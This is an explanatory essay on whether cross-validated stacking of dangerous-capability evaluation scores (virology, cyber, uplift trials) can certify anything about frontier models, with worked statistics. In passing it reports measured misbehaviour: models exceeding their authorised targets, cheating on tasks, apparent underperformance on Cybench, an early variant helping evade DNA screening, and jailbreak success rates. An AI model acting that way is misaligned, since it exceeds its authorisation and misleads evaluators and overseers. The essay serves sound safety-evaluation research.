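# Combining dangerous-capability evaluations with cross-validated stacking weights, and what the weights can certify about a frontier model

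## Dangerous-capability evaluations, stacked generalisation and the idea of certifying a model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computers, or carrying out AI research without people. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) run many such evaluations before a release, and outside organisations run more. The evaluations produce scores on different scales, and somebody has to judge from these scores how dangerous the model is.

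Stacked generalisation, or stacking, is a statistical method for combining several predictions into one, using weights learned from their past performance. Applied to evaluations, it would give each model a single score, with weights based on data rather than opinion. Nobody appears to have published stacking weights for dangerous-capability evaluations, so we have to use the statistics and the closest available evidence to work out whether such a score could support any claim about a model, especially about untested capabilities.

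### What the evaluations are and who runs them

*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind dangerous-capability evaluations, describes the usual procedure. The tester works out how a model could cause harm, then designs proxy tasks that stand in for a harmful act such as creating a pathogen.

A current example is a virology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September. The card's working hypothesis is that laboratory skill, especially the kind learned only at the bench, is one of the main obstacles between a novice and a known biological threat. The test, one proxy for that skill, consists of 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model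 gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI used 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, as the score to watch for. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%.

For cyber security, OpenAI used ExploitBench among other tests. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives the source code, the patch that fixed the flaw and a set of debugging tools, and tries to build a working attack. There are 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. A model gets full marks for a flaw if it reaches the final milestone in any of five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspects that the model's memory of old, public flaws inflated the result, so it built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra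 also did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the second version.

Developers do much of this testing themselves, but governments do some. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a mock corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI, a US federal body, evaluates models under a voluntary arrangement.

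Private evaluators depend on the access a developer grants them and often work fast. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the team got access to OpenAI's newest flagship on October 26, 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. Its final report followed on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which covers an earlier model, OpenAI advised on elicitation (the effort to get a model's best performance on a test) while SecureBio kept control of the method.

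The scores help to judge whether a model has reached a danger threshold, the level of capability at which a developer's or regulator's policy requires further safeguards. Danger thresholds describe what a model can do in the real world, and no benchmark percentage is equivalent to that. OpenAI, for example, counts a model as Critical in cyber security if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gives many of its evaluations an "indicative" threshold, like the 31% in virology, and people then weigh the scores together with expert assessments. Some tests have no indicative threshold. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI on a simulation of several weeks of laboratory work for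 which the company does not yet know what score would be worrying.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to elicit it. Propensity is what the model tends to do without that effort. Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from misusing a capable model, such as refusals trained into the model and separate classifiers that block requests.

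These can move in opposite directions. GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking computers, but it was less likely to go beyond its authorised target when OpenAI gave the models hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Safeguards can change within a single round of testing. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra built on the same underlying checkpoint (a saved state of the model). One early variant, with the outer classifiers off, rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request.

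Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes a private evaluator's results, reports such measures separately. For GPT-6.2 Astra it lists a 2.9% chance that a single jailbreak attempt yields help with biological weapons, and a 0.8% rate of cheating on ordinary tasks. Neither number measures how much virology the model knows, so a weighted score meant to track capability should leave both out.

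In practice safeguards leak into capability scores anyway, because a refused question earns no marks. OpenAI handles this by reporting a second figure in which every refusal counts as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound. These are the four tests of laboratory skill for GPT-6 Astra:

| Evaluation | Score | Refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
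| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (108 questions) | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, whether the model scores above or below the threshold depends on how refusals are treated. Refusals also make models harder to compare. GPT-6 Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training rather than new ability. Someone fitting weights to a series of past models would therefore be treating a change in refusal behaviour as a change in ability.

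### Stacking in plain words

Suppose a café owner wants to know how many lunches to prepare tomorrow. Her cook guesses from the weather, her waiter from the bookings and her cashier from last week's takings. If she has a notebook of past guesses and of lunches actually sold, she can find the weighted average of the three that would have come closest over the whole record. This can do better than the plain average or listening only to whoever has been closest so far. Say the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The guesses for tomorrow are 70, 56 and 58, so the weighted average is 14 + 28 + 17.4 = 59.4, and she prepares 59 lunches.

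Each of the three has a rule, such as so many extra lunches per degree of warmth, and a rule tuned to match last year's sales will look excellent when tested on those same sales. So the owner hides January, has everyone set their rule from the other eleven months, and records what those rules predict for January. She does the same for every other month. When she fits the weights, she uses only these predictions, which were made for days that played no part in setting the rules. The hiding and checking is called cross-validation, and fitting weights to the results is called stacking.

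With evaluations, earlier AI models take the place of the café's days. Each evaluation score is a signal, like the weather or the bookings, and a simple rule turns it into a prediction of some outcome, which is the target. The café can use its count of lunches as the target, but nobody has a comparable count of how dangerous each past model was. Evaluators need a substitute, and their choice of it matters more than the arithmetic. Also, if the café starts serving dinner, weights that predicted lunches well give little assurance that they will predict dinners.

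Stacking goes back to Wolpert's *Stacked Generalization* (1992). Researchers commonly used cross-validation to pick the best of several predictors and discard the rest, a "winner-takes-all" practice that Wolpert thought crude. He proposed instead a second round of learning, which is trained to produce the right answer from the predictors' guesses about cases held out from their training, and so can learn each predictor's biases and correct for them. A weighted average is a simple form of this second round. Wolpert tested stacking on converting text into phonemes, where it beat the separate predictors, and on a single surface-fitting program, which it also improved. He concluded that one should use some version of stacking for almost any real-world generalisation problem.

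That was a bold conclusion to draw from two experiments of his own, other people's results and some abstract argument, though the method has done well since. The two leading entries in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings, for example, blended their predictors in much the same way. But those problems have a great many cases, such as the thousands of words in a dictionary whose pronunciation is known, while someone who wants to stack dangerous-capability evaluations has perhaps a few dozen earlier models.

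### What "independent" means

Several pieces of evidence are better than one if they are independent, but people who discuss evaluations use "independent" in at least three different senses.

Often they mean that a different organisation ran the test. This is useful because a developer has an interest in the outcome, and AISI adds that state bodies can bring national-security expertise that others lack. But different organisations frequently run the same test. OpenAI and SecureBio both ran SecureBio's virology questions on GPT-6 Astra, and got 55.78% and 57.8% respectively (SecureBio excludes refused questions). The agreement is good evidence that both teams ran the test competently, but almost no evidence about whether the questions capture what a would-be attacker needs. In cyber security, Anthropic reports ExploitBench and CyScenarioBench results for its Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ran ExploitBench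 on GPT-6 Astra, and the security firm Irregular ran CyScenarioBench on it.

They could instead mean that the tests use different tasks. The four laboratory tests in the table meet this definition, since each has its own questions and their formats differ. But GPT-6 Astra refused some questions in all four, and a refusal can only lower a score, so the tests shared an error despite their different questions. The two columns differ by 4 to 27 points, always in the same direction.

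What makes averaging work is the statistician's sense, that the errors are uncorrelated. Suppose each of K evaluations measures the same capability with an error of typical size σ (the standard deviation), and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The error of their plain average then has variance

σ² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K.

With ten evaluations, the typical error falls to 0.32σ if ρ = 0, but only to 0.91σ if ρ = 0.8. In the second case, adding more evaluations of the same sort cannot bring the error below 0.89σ. Using different organisations and different tasks is worthwhile because it may lower ρ, but it does not guarantee that ρ will be low.

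The problem is correlation between the evaluations' errors, which is easy to confuse with correlation between their scores. If ten evaluations all rank a set of models in the same order because some of the models really are more capable, the scores correlate strongly and nothing is wrong. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the true value that the scores were supposed to match, which is another reason the target matters.

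### What it would take to certify a model

Here, "certify" means to support a stated claim, at a stated confidence, under stated assumptions. This is narrower than the everyday sense of giving a stamp of approval. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks in which a model handles text) per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks are similar to those in AISI's suite. The cap and the similarity are the assumptions. The 80% success rate is part of the claim, while the confidence comes from the error band that AISI computes by resampling its tasks and runs.

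Four claims are worth testing against the weights, and they differ a great deal in how far they reach beyond the data.

1. A claim about a test already run. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, a success shows conclusively that the capability is there, and a score allows statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set. If the 322 virology questions were a random sample from a large pool, GPT-6 Astra's score on the whole pool would lie within about five points of 56%, at 95% confidence. A low score is weaker evidence, since better elicitation might have raised it; OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound for this reason. None of this needs stacking.

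2. A claim about a known test that nobody has run on this model. An evaluator with a few days of access may have no time for a long cyber range. If earlier models have taken both the range and the shorter tests, their results are a record from which to predict the missing score. This is the café owner's problem, and stacking was made for it.

3. A claim about a capability that no test covers. AISI's ranges, for example, have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, as AISI notes. If no test includes them, no earlier model has a score for attacking a network that people are busy defending, and there is nothing to fit the weights to. Any support has to come from an argument that the untested capability goes along with the tested ones.

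4. A claim about safety as a whole, meaning that the model's release will not lead to severe harm. Capability is only one part of this. The rest depends on the model's propensities, the strength of its safeguards, who uses it, and how well prepared the potential victims are.

If capability scores showed that a model was unable to do serious damage, they could support a claim of safety almost alone, because the model's propensities and safeguards would hardly matter. That argument is getting harder to make for the strongest models. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cyber security and High in biology and chemistry, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI also rates it High in AI self-improvement.

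## What the weights are fitted to predict

An evaluation score records how a model did on, for example, 322 virology questions or 41 browser flaws, with certain tools in a certain week. Stacking also needs a target for the weighted scores to predict. Nobody has measured how dangerous past models were, so someone has to choose a substitute, and that choice determines most of what the weights mean.

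### The data table

Each row of the data table is a reference model, an earlier model with known results. Each column is an evaluation, and one extra column holds the target. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) contains enough results to build a small table. Meta compared its own model with three others that anyone can download. It tested them on a multiple-choice exam on hazardous cyber knowledge, 40 problems from professional hacking competitions (Cybench), ten practice machines from the Hack The Box platform, and 12 private exploit-writing tasks.

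| Reference model | Written test (% correct) | Cybench (solved, of 40) | Hack The Box (% of steps) | Exploit writing (solved, of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5 | 7 | 54.2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0 | 10 | 53.7 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4 | 11 | 41.9 | 2 |
| Code World Model | 63.6 | 10 | 41.0 | 1 |

Take the written test and Cybench as the evaluations, and Hack The Box as the target. The rule that turns a written score into a prediction about Hack The Box is called a base predictor. The simplest kind is a straight line, target = a + b × score, with a and b chosen to minimise the squared error. If we leave out Llama 4 Maverick, the best line through the other three models is

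steps = 1.703 × written score − 64.6.

For Llama's score of 70.5, the line gives 55.5%, and the true figure is 54.2%. The line was fitted without Llama's data, so 55.5% is an out-of-fold prediction. Repeating this for every model and both evaluations gives each model two such predictions. The stacking weights are the two non-negative numbers, adding up to one, that bring the weighted average of these predictions closest to the true values. Here they are 1 for the written test and 0 for Cybench.

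If exploit writing is the target instead and every score stays the same, the weights become 0.33 for the written test and 0.67 for Cybench. The ranking of the models also changes. With the lines refitted to all four models, Llama 4 Maverick has a stacked score of 55% of the Hack The Box steps and gpt-oss-120b has 40%, so Llama appears to be the better hacker. With exploit writing as the target, gpt-oss-120b is ahead, by 1.8 exploits to 1.1.

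Meta did not make this calculation, and four models, whose scores in the exploit column differ by only one task, are far too few to show much about hacking. But there is a plausible reason why fitting to the two targets would favour different tests. On Hack The Box, Meta told the models what kinds of flaw were present, and when a model failed a step, Meta supplied the answer and let it continue. Book knowledge may help more under those conditions.

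In tables built from published results, two entries in the same column may also not be comparable. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards, and that they use terms like "low-refusal" without defining them. Entries in the same row can describe different snapshots of a model. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the highest automated score from several snapshots, but ran its trials with people on one earlier snapshot.

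Updating a test's software can change which model scores higher. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version of the virology troubleshooting test. After Anthropic updated the test to support newer models' settings, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic considers such differences meaningless, and it is probably right, but a least-squares fit treats them like any other differences.

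### A more realistic evaluation as the target

The easiest target to get is the score on another evaluation that is slower and closer to real conditions than the evaluations used as predictors. Any available model, old or new, can be scored if someone is willing to test it. In practice that gives a few dozen models at most, which limits what cross-validation can guarantee.

The most realistic tests tend to be the newest, so they have the shortest record. Turner describes one that Sequitur Research ran on GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. It designed the experiment, operated instruments, handled samples and had to recover from its mistakes, without steering once the run began. The result could be a good target for written biology tests to predict, but only after somebody has run the test on many older models.

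Making the target more realistic also tends to remove the variation needed to fit the weights. None of Meta's four models took over any of the ten Hack The Box machines. Full takeover is the result an attacker would want, but every model scored zero on it, so every set of weights predicts it equally well. The partial score does vary, but partly because Meta helped the models past the steps they failed.

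Such a target is biased because it is still a test. Meta points out that its cyber tests lacked the monitoring software, identity systems and responding defenders of a real company network. Meta also saw gpt-oss-120b describe how to solve some Cybench problems without solving them, possibly because of its safety training. If a model underperforms in this way on both the quick tests and the realistic one, the quick tests will predict the realistic one well, but both will understate what the model can do. The weights would then describe only how informative each quick test is about the realistic one.

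### Laboratory trials as the target

A controlled trial directly measures how much a model helps people. Some participants get the model and others do not, and the difference in their performance is the model's uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The team ran it for the research organisation Active Site between June and August 2025.

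Of 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, 77 were randomly given access to the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

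The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so, not a significant difference. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059), and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without. In an analysis designed after the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

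Informed people at the time took the models' scores on written tests to point to an effect that did not appear. Hong and colleagues had picked the models for their high scores on biology benchmarks. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Experts and practised forecasters expected 27.0% of the people with AI to finish the core tasks, and 12.0% of the others.

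That result is weaker evidence against written tests than it looks. Low completion rates left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants could also switch freely between models, so the trial supplies only one row of the data table, for a pool of strong models. Testing whether models with higher written scores help people more would require separate results for weaker and stronger models.

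*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a computer-based trial with a very different outcome. In it, 57 novices worked on problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it, above the virologists' average.

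A model's skill at written questions therefore does help a user whose task is also to answer written questions, but the model's own score is a poor guide to the user's score. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492 and novices using models scored 0.253. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard general test, the best model alone scored 0.211 and novices using models scored 0.278. The novices' score was thus about 0.5 times the model score on the first test and 1.3 times on the second.

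Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the benchmarks and their trial disagreed. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing cell culture might have helped. The first reason would mean that the benchmarks overstate the danger from novices, and the second that the trial understates the danger from novices with more practice. Both could be true, and METR says it does not yet know whether the results of such trials are too high or too low.

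Automatic grading also raises doubts about validity. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA fragments that can get past DNA order screening. The test's automatic grading may reject some approaches that would work and pass designs that would not yield a functioning virus.

Very few models have a value from a trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and credited only Anthropic with one. More trials have followed. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus. The trial compared Reflection's own model with a rival, Kimi K3, and the result was not statistically significant.

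The closest thing to a series comes from Anthropic, which asked biologists with doctorates to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The protocols averaged 5.6 failures with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the later Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also beat Opus 4.6 on the virology troubleshooting test, by 0.574 to 0.483, so the test and the trial rank these two models the same way. But two rankings of two models would agree by chance half the time. The Opus 4.5 group also had four days for the task while the others had three, which may be why Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5.

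The gaps in this column are not random either. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, so weaker models will tend to have no target value, and the weights would be fitted to a narrow range of strong models. Uplift also depends on the comparison. Active Site compared AI with the internet and Reflection compared its model with Kimi K3, while Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies should not be compared directly. Stacking should therefore not combine these estimates in one target column.

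Fitting the weights to real outcomes would require a trial result for each model, and the number of participants is a bigger obstacle than the money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but METR says that most of this was fixed cost, so adding another model would cost less. With 77 participants and a success rate near 5%, the measured rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a model with a true rate of 5% is hard to tell from one with 10%. Testing twenty models with 77 people each would take 1,540 novices and still give a noisy target. The fitted weights would show which written tests best predict how much a model helps novices with that particular workflow, but not how much it helps experts, who might be the more dangerous users.

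### Expert judgement as the target

Experts can judge how dangerous a model's help is without waiting for people to succeed or fail in a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at Amazon in which 527 novices wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only a search engine. Experts rated every plan at least four times without knowing which plans had involved the model.

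The result depends heavily on what one asks the experts. One criterion required at least 10% of the rated work to match the teaching of an experienced instructor with a doctorate. The model passed in all four domains, with between 19% and 69% of the work reaching that level. It passed only in the radiological domain when the criterion was whether plans were better with the model than with public tools, by a statistically reliable margin of at least a tenth of the rating scale. Weights fitted to these two judgements could easily differ, even though both concern the same model in the same study.

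The ratings are biased in that they are themselves predictions. Nobody carried out the plans, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could be allowed to. The ratings are also coarse. Anthropic has experts rate uplift from 0 to 4, and the median rating was 2 for Claude Mythos Preview and again for the later Mythos 5.1 in biology. In chemistry, two experts rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

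A developer's formal decision about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is a bad target, although it is more widely available because many releases come with one. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 can significantly help people with basic training to make known weapons, and treats the model as having crossed that threshold as a precaution. Weights fitted to such decisions would partly predict the company's caution. The target also stops varying once a developer places all its new models above a threshold.

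Worse, the people who decide whether a model has crossed the threshold look at the evaluation scores first. Anthropic cites its automated virology results to support its view that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed it. If those results are also columns in the table, the fitted weights will mostly recover how much the company relied on each test. Expert ratings avoid this problem if the raters never see the scores, as in Amazon's study.

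### Recorded harm as the target

The evaluations are ultimately about real harm, but for biological weapons the weights can't usefully be fitted to predict it. There is no publicly known mass-casualty biological attack that an AI model made possible, so the outcome would be recorded as zero for every model.

Cyber attacks are much more common, but victims often cannot tell which model the attackers used, or whether they used several. Even perfect records would reflect safeguards as well as capability. Suppose developers put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models, and the safeguards work. Then the most capable models will have the least recorded harm, and the base predictors will associate higher virology scores with less harm. Someone who read the stacked score as a measure of capability would mistake the most capable models for the least capable.

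The link from trials to harm also rests on judgement for now. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is useful as a considered opinion about how much a trial matters, but it can't be entered in the table as an observation.

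### Whether a proxy target makes the exercise circular

Every usable target is a proxy for danger, so a critic could say that stacking only predicts tests from other tests and never measures danger itself. If all the tests are wrong in the same way, fitting weights among them will not reveal the error.

I think, the critic might add, that a good fit would then only make people overconfident. The arithmetic of correlation gives this worry some support. Let r₁ be the correlation between the stacked score and the proxy, and r₂ the correlation between the proxy and real danger. The correlation between the stacked score and real danger can then lie anywhere in the range

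r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

If the stacked score has a correlation of r₁ = 0.9 with the proxy it is fitted to predict, and the proxy has a correlation of r₂ = 0.6 with the outcome it stands for, the correlation between the score and that outcome could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. Even if the score predicted the proxy perfectly, its correlation with the outcome would be 0.6. Cross-validation can estimate r₁ but not r₂, which nobody knows.

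Still, predicting a proxy is not circular if the proxy could have come out differently. The Active Site trial did come out differently from what most people expected from written tests, so it contained information that the tests lacked. A threshold decision based on the test scores contains much less new information. The critic is right about any target that could not surprise someone who knew all the evaluation scores.

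There is also a practical reason to predict the result of a slow test from quick ones. Setting up the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. METR proposes running trials about twice a year, alongside the ordinary release schedule, and using them to check the benchmarks that developers can run on every model in between. This approach works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which rules out models whose weights anyone can download. Stacking would be a natural way to check the benchmarks, since it would show which ones deserve some trust and how much.

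None of these studies fitted stacking weights. Hong and colleagues used cross-validation to choose one of several statistical models of their participants, which is the winner-takes-all practice that Wolpert wanted to replace. On METR's schedule, the target column would fill slowly. If each trial tested four models separately, twenty rows would take two and a half years, and by then few people would still use the models in the oldest rows.

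## Fitting the weights and reading them

Suppose an evaluator has chosen a target, such as the share of steps a model completes on a slow cyber range. She knows its value for 24 reference models, which have also taken five quicker evaluations. She can then find the weights with a short calculation. Interpreting them is harder, because they are easily mistaken for grades of the five evaluations.

### The algorithm

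Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez (2026), in *Super Learner*, set out the usual recipe for medical researchers. With AI models in place of patients, it goes like this:

1. Split the 24 reference models into folds, for example eight folds of three.
2. Set one fold aside, and fit all five base predictors on the other 21 models.
3. Use them to predict the target for the three models in the fold.
4. Do the same for every other fold. Each model sits out exactly once, so this fills a table of out-of-fold predictions with 24 rows and five columns.
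5. Find the weights w₁ to w₅ that minimise the sum, over all 24 models, of (target − w₁p₁ − w₂p₂ − … − w₅p₅)², where p₁ to p₅ are that model's out-of-fold predictions.
6. Refit each base predictor on all 24 models.
7. Put the new model's five scores into the refitted predictors. The weighted combination of their predictions is the stacked score.

AI models come in families, which complicates the first step. If two variants of one model land in different folds, the base predictors are tested on a model much like one they were trained on. Pita Zambrano and Luque-Fernandez advise keeping clusters of dependent cases in one fold, which here would mean keeping all the variants of a model together. An evaluator who drops evaluations because they seem unrelated to the target must also repeat that selection within each fold. Otherwise, the held-out models will have influenced the choice of predictors.

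Meta's four models are few enough to show the whole table. With one model per fold and Hack The Box as the target, steps 1 to 4 give:

| Reference model | Hack The Box (% of steps) | Predicted from written test | Predicted from Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2 | 55.5 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 53.7 | 51.4 | 43.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.9 | 36.8 | 45.1 |
| Code World Model | 41.0 | 45.2 | 48.3 |

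The mean squared error is 12.5 for the written test and 64.8 for Cybench. Cybench should get no weight because of how its errors relate to the written test's, which these two numbers alone don't show.

### Why the predictions must be out-of-fold

Even with so few models, the folds are needed, because fitting the weights to predictions for models that the base predictors have already seen can favor a predictor that overfits. For example, a cubic curve can pass exactly through all four pairs of written score and Hack The Box result in Meta's table. If we add this curve as a base predictor, its in-sample error is zero, while the straight line has a mean squared error of 3.1, so in-sample fitting puts all the weight on the curve. For a new model that scores 75% on the written test, the straight line predicts 62% of the Hack The Box steps, but the curve predicts 26%, which is fewer than any of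 the four models completed.

When we leave out each model in turn, a curve through the other three misses the omitted model by 4 to 11 percentage points. The curve's mean squared error is 55.2, against 12.5 for the line, and stacking gives all the weight to the line.

Chen, Klusowski and Tan (2023), in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*, note that in-sample fitting likewise puts all the weight on the most complex candidate whenever the candidates are nested, meaning that each includes the previous one as a special case. The folds remove this bias from the base predictors but not entirely from the weights, because step 5 still picks the weights that perform best on these 24 models.

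### Two predictors by hand

With only two base predictors, A and B, one can work out the weights on paper. Let e₁ and e₂ be their out-of-fold errors (target minus prediction) for a given model. Let v₁ and v₂ be the means of e₁² and e₂² over the reference models, and c the mean of the product e₁e₂. If A has weight w₁ and B has weight 1 − w₁, the combined error for each model is w₁e₁ + (1 − w₁)e₂. Squaring this and averaging over the models gives

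mean squared error = w₁²v₁ + (1 − w₁)²v₂ + 2w₁(1 − w₁)c.

At the minimum the derivative with respect to w₁ is zero:

2w₁v₁ − 2(1 − w₁)v₂ + 2(1 − 2w₁)c = 0.

Collecting the terms in w₁ gives

w₁ = (v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c).

The denominator is the mean of (e₁ − e₂)², which equals the mean squared difference between the two predictions. It is positive unless A and B make the same prediction for every model, so the solution is a minimum. The teaching notes *Combination of Forecasts* derive the same formula for unbiased forecasts, with variances and a covariance in place of v₁, v₂ and c. They also note that two equally accurate forecasts get equal weights no matter how correlated their errors are.

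Take four reference models that completed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of a cyber range:

| Reference model | Target | A predicts | A's error | B predicts | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 45 | −5 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 55 | 5 | 70 | −10 |
| 4 | 80 | 85 | −5 | 90 | −10 |

Here v₁ = 25 and v₂ = 100. The products of the errors are 50, −50, −50 and 50, so c = 0. The formula gives w₁ = 100/125 = 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for B. The mean squared error of the combination is 0.64 × 25 + 0.04 × 100 = 20. A alone has a mean squared error of 25, so adding B helps even though B's own mean squared error is four times as large as A's.

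Suppose B had predicted 50 for the second model instead of 30. Its error changes from 10 to −10. B is as accurate as before, since v₂ is still 100, but the products are now 50, 50, −50 and 50, so c = 25. The formula gives w₁ = 75/75 = 1, so B's weight is 0.

B gets a positive weight only if c is less than v₁. This means the correlation between the errors (measured around zero) has to be lower than the ratio of A's typical error to B's, which is 5/10 here. A less accurate evaluation can still be useful, but its errors have to be less correlated with A's.

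Meta's Cybench results show how small a difference can decide whether an evaluation gets any weight. With Hack The Box as the target, c is 12.54 and the written test's v₁ is 12.45, so the formula gives the written test a weight of 1.002. Banning negative weights reduces this to 1 and leaves Cybench with 0. If Llama 4 Maverick had completed 54.3% of the steps instead of 54.2%, Cybench would have got a tiny positive weight.

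### Negative weights and how to prevent them

When c is greater than v₁, the formula gives B a negative weight. For example, with v₁ = 25, v₂ = 100 and c = 40, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33, so the combination starts from A's prediction and moves away from B's. In theory this lowers the mean squared error to 20. The improvement could be real with thousands of cases, but with a few dozen it is more likely to be noise. It would also be hard to defend a score that falls because a model did better at writing exploits.

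Leo Breiman turned Wolpert's idea into a weighted sum in 1996. According to Chen and colleagues, he found that the predictions were highly correlated, because they were all predictions of the same outcome, and that unconstrained weights often overfitted. He first tried restricting the sum of the squared weights, then settled on requiring every weight to be zero or more, a method called non-negative least squares. Breiman did not force the weights to add up to one, but in his experiments they came close. The weights in Meta's table also add up to nearly one, with 1.005 and 0 for Hack The Box, and 0.34 and 0.70 for exploit writing.

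Chen and colleagues also prove that a close variant of Breiman's method has a lower expected error than the best single model picked by standard criteria. Their proof covers nested regressions that differ by at least three dimensions. Dangerous-capability evaluations are not nested (a virology test is not a simpler version of a hacking test), so the result is encouraging but doesn't apply directly.

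The constraint may matter less when the target is a yes or no, such as whether a model completes an attack. Ting and Witten (1999), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, stacked three learning algorithms on ten classification problems, with and without the constraint, and the error rates never differed by more than 0.6 percentage points. Ting and Witten still recommended the constraint because it made the weights easier to read. In one case it changed weights of −0.42, 0.47 and 0.56 to 0, 0.37 and 0.43, with the two positive weights shrinking to make up for the loss of the negative one.

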